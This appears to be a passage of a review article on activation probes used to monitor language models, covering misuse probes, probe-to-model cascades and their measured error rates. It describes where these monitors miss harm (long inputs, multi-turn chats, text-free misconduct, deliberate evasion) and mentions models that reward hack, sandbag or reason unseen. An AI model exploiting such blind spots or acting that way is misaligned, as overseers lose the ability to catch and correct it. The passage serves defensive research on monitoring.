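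More varied training data solved the length problem about as well as a better probe design did. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data reduced its miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Neither change helped much with multi-turn conversations. The window and attention probes still missed more than a quarter of the harmful ones, possibly because the training data included only 41 multi-turn examples.

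Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.50% for one of their probes, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures contradict their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The paper also gives a missed harmful request a weight of 5, but the published totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the probe would have a lower error than Pro but still a higher error than Flash. The probes clearly achieve an error rate similar to that of the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

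### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the cheap classifier for easy cases and the expensive one for the rest. It needs two cutoffs. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower cutoff and flags it if the score is above the upper one. In between, it asks a language model. The average cost is

cost per request = cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the language model

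*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had already found that probes work well as a first stage. Its linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In the Gemini study, a cascade in which a probe passed some requests to 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighted error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of requests. Passing on more increased the error, presumably because the probe was right more often than Flash about the extra requests.

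The improvement over Flash alone is uncertain, because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data. The saving is much more certain. A cascade can't correct the probe when it confidently scores a harmful request as harmless, because the language model never sees that request. A cascade built on the averaging probe would therefore fail on long inputs, however good its second stage was.

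Deliberate attempts to evade detection remain an unsolved problem for probes and language-model monitors alike.

### One cutoff on several kinds of traffic

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe that allows a direct comparison between synthetic and deployment conversations. The probe is for Beam, a language model developed by their company, Reflection AI. Beam can work as an agent, running commands and reading the results over a long session. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can depend on what happened earlier. A language model divided the training conversations into passages and labelled more than a million passages as harmful or harmless.

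The researchers set one cutoff to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations and another to flag at most 5%. At the 1% cutoff, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations but only 72.7% of harmful deployment conversations. At the 5% cutoff, it caught 97.8% of the harmful synthetic conversations and 92.5% of the harmful deployment ones, and it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless deployment ones. More than half of the training conversations came from deployment, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the gap. Real misuse may be less blatant than synthetic misuse.

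The looser cutoff's false alarm rate varied widely between sources of data. It flagged about 19% of harmless conversations from one outside supplier, though that figure is imprecise, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The rate over the whole test set was 5.4%, close to the target. A developer who checked only the overall rate would not know the false alarm rate for a particular group of users.

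All of these rates probably make the probe look somewhat more accurate than it is. When the labelling model could not clearly label a passage as harmful or harmless, the researchers excluded it from both training and scoring, so the test lacks many of the most ambiguous cases.

### A property of the request, not a state of the model

Misuse probes are the most thoroughly tested probes in practical use, but their labels describe what a user asks for. A request for a working computer virus is harmful whether Gemini would refuse it, comply with it, or misunderstand it. The Gemini probes can therefore be accurate without detecting anything about what Gemini believes or intends.

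The Beam probe's training labels cover both requests and harmful help given by the assistant. Some of the recorded conversations came from other models. Alfano and colleagues ran that text through Beam and recorded the activations, so a "harmful assistance" label could describe something Beam had only read, not its own conduct. All the labels came from a language model that was given only the text, so nothing in the training required the probe to detect a state that the text didn't reveal.

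Text-only classifiers do about as well as probes when the request stands alone. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the Beam probe had an AUROC of 0.962, while three text-only language models scored 0.948 to 0.957. Those models did slightly better than the probe at cutoffs that gave few false alarms.

In long agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at the looser cutoff, compared with 72.7% for the best of the three language models, but it also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). The probe was trained on a million labelled passages, while the language models were given only a prompt, so the probe's advantage may come from that training rather than from the activations. Testing a text-only classifier trained on the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

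It is unclear whether the probe can tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. It flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless conversations. Information from an earlier request might be carrying over and raising the probe's score on later passages. But the researchers read some of the flagged passages and thought that many were harmful and had been mislabelled.

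Other probes try to detect what the model itself is doing. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire takes the signal as evidence that models know they are cheating. These probes come closer to reading an internal state, because their labels depend on the model's behaviour. But an agent that cheats on a test often leaves evidence in its commands and written reasoning, and a probe could respond to that evidence without detecting any knowledge of wrongdoing.

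Probes for other kinds of conduct do depend on such evidence. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A probe may still be useful after losing 8 points, but losing 38 would bring even a perfect one close to guessing. This dependence matters most for misconduct that isn't mentioned in the model's output, where a text monitor is least useful.

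### Internal readings in current use

The best-established use of probes in deployed systems is to select conversations to examine more closely. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. According to Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic's probe is linear and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, whereas Google's and OpenAI's probes first transform each activation and then weight the tokens by attention.

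*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI also applies probes to its own agents, as part of a system that monitors internal traffic for unauthorised behaviour so that staff can step in before an incident grows. Activation probes are the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. These tests can show that the layers together catch known kinds of misconduct, but measuring the probes' reliability would also require knowing what they failed to flag for the next layer.

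Internal readings also help Anthropic explain incidents after they happen, and its interpretability team has contributed to investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models completely towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Readings can also inform an audit before a release, as natural language autoencoders did for Claude Opus 4.6.

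Lindsey says activation monitoring is urgent because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

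These uses need different kinds of validation. For misuse probes, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have published error rates for separate kinds of input, so a developer can judge how far to trust a flag on each kind. A developer would have to measure those rates again whenever the model changed, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested frozen probes after routine updates. Investigators of a single incident can't rely on an error rate in the same way, because they often need to know what the model was "thinking", as Lindsey puts it, when it acted, and nobody has thousands of similar incidents with known answers. They can instead vary the circumstances, as Anthropic did to check its readings of Opus 4.6.
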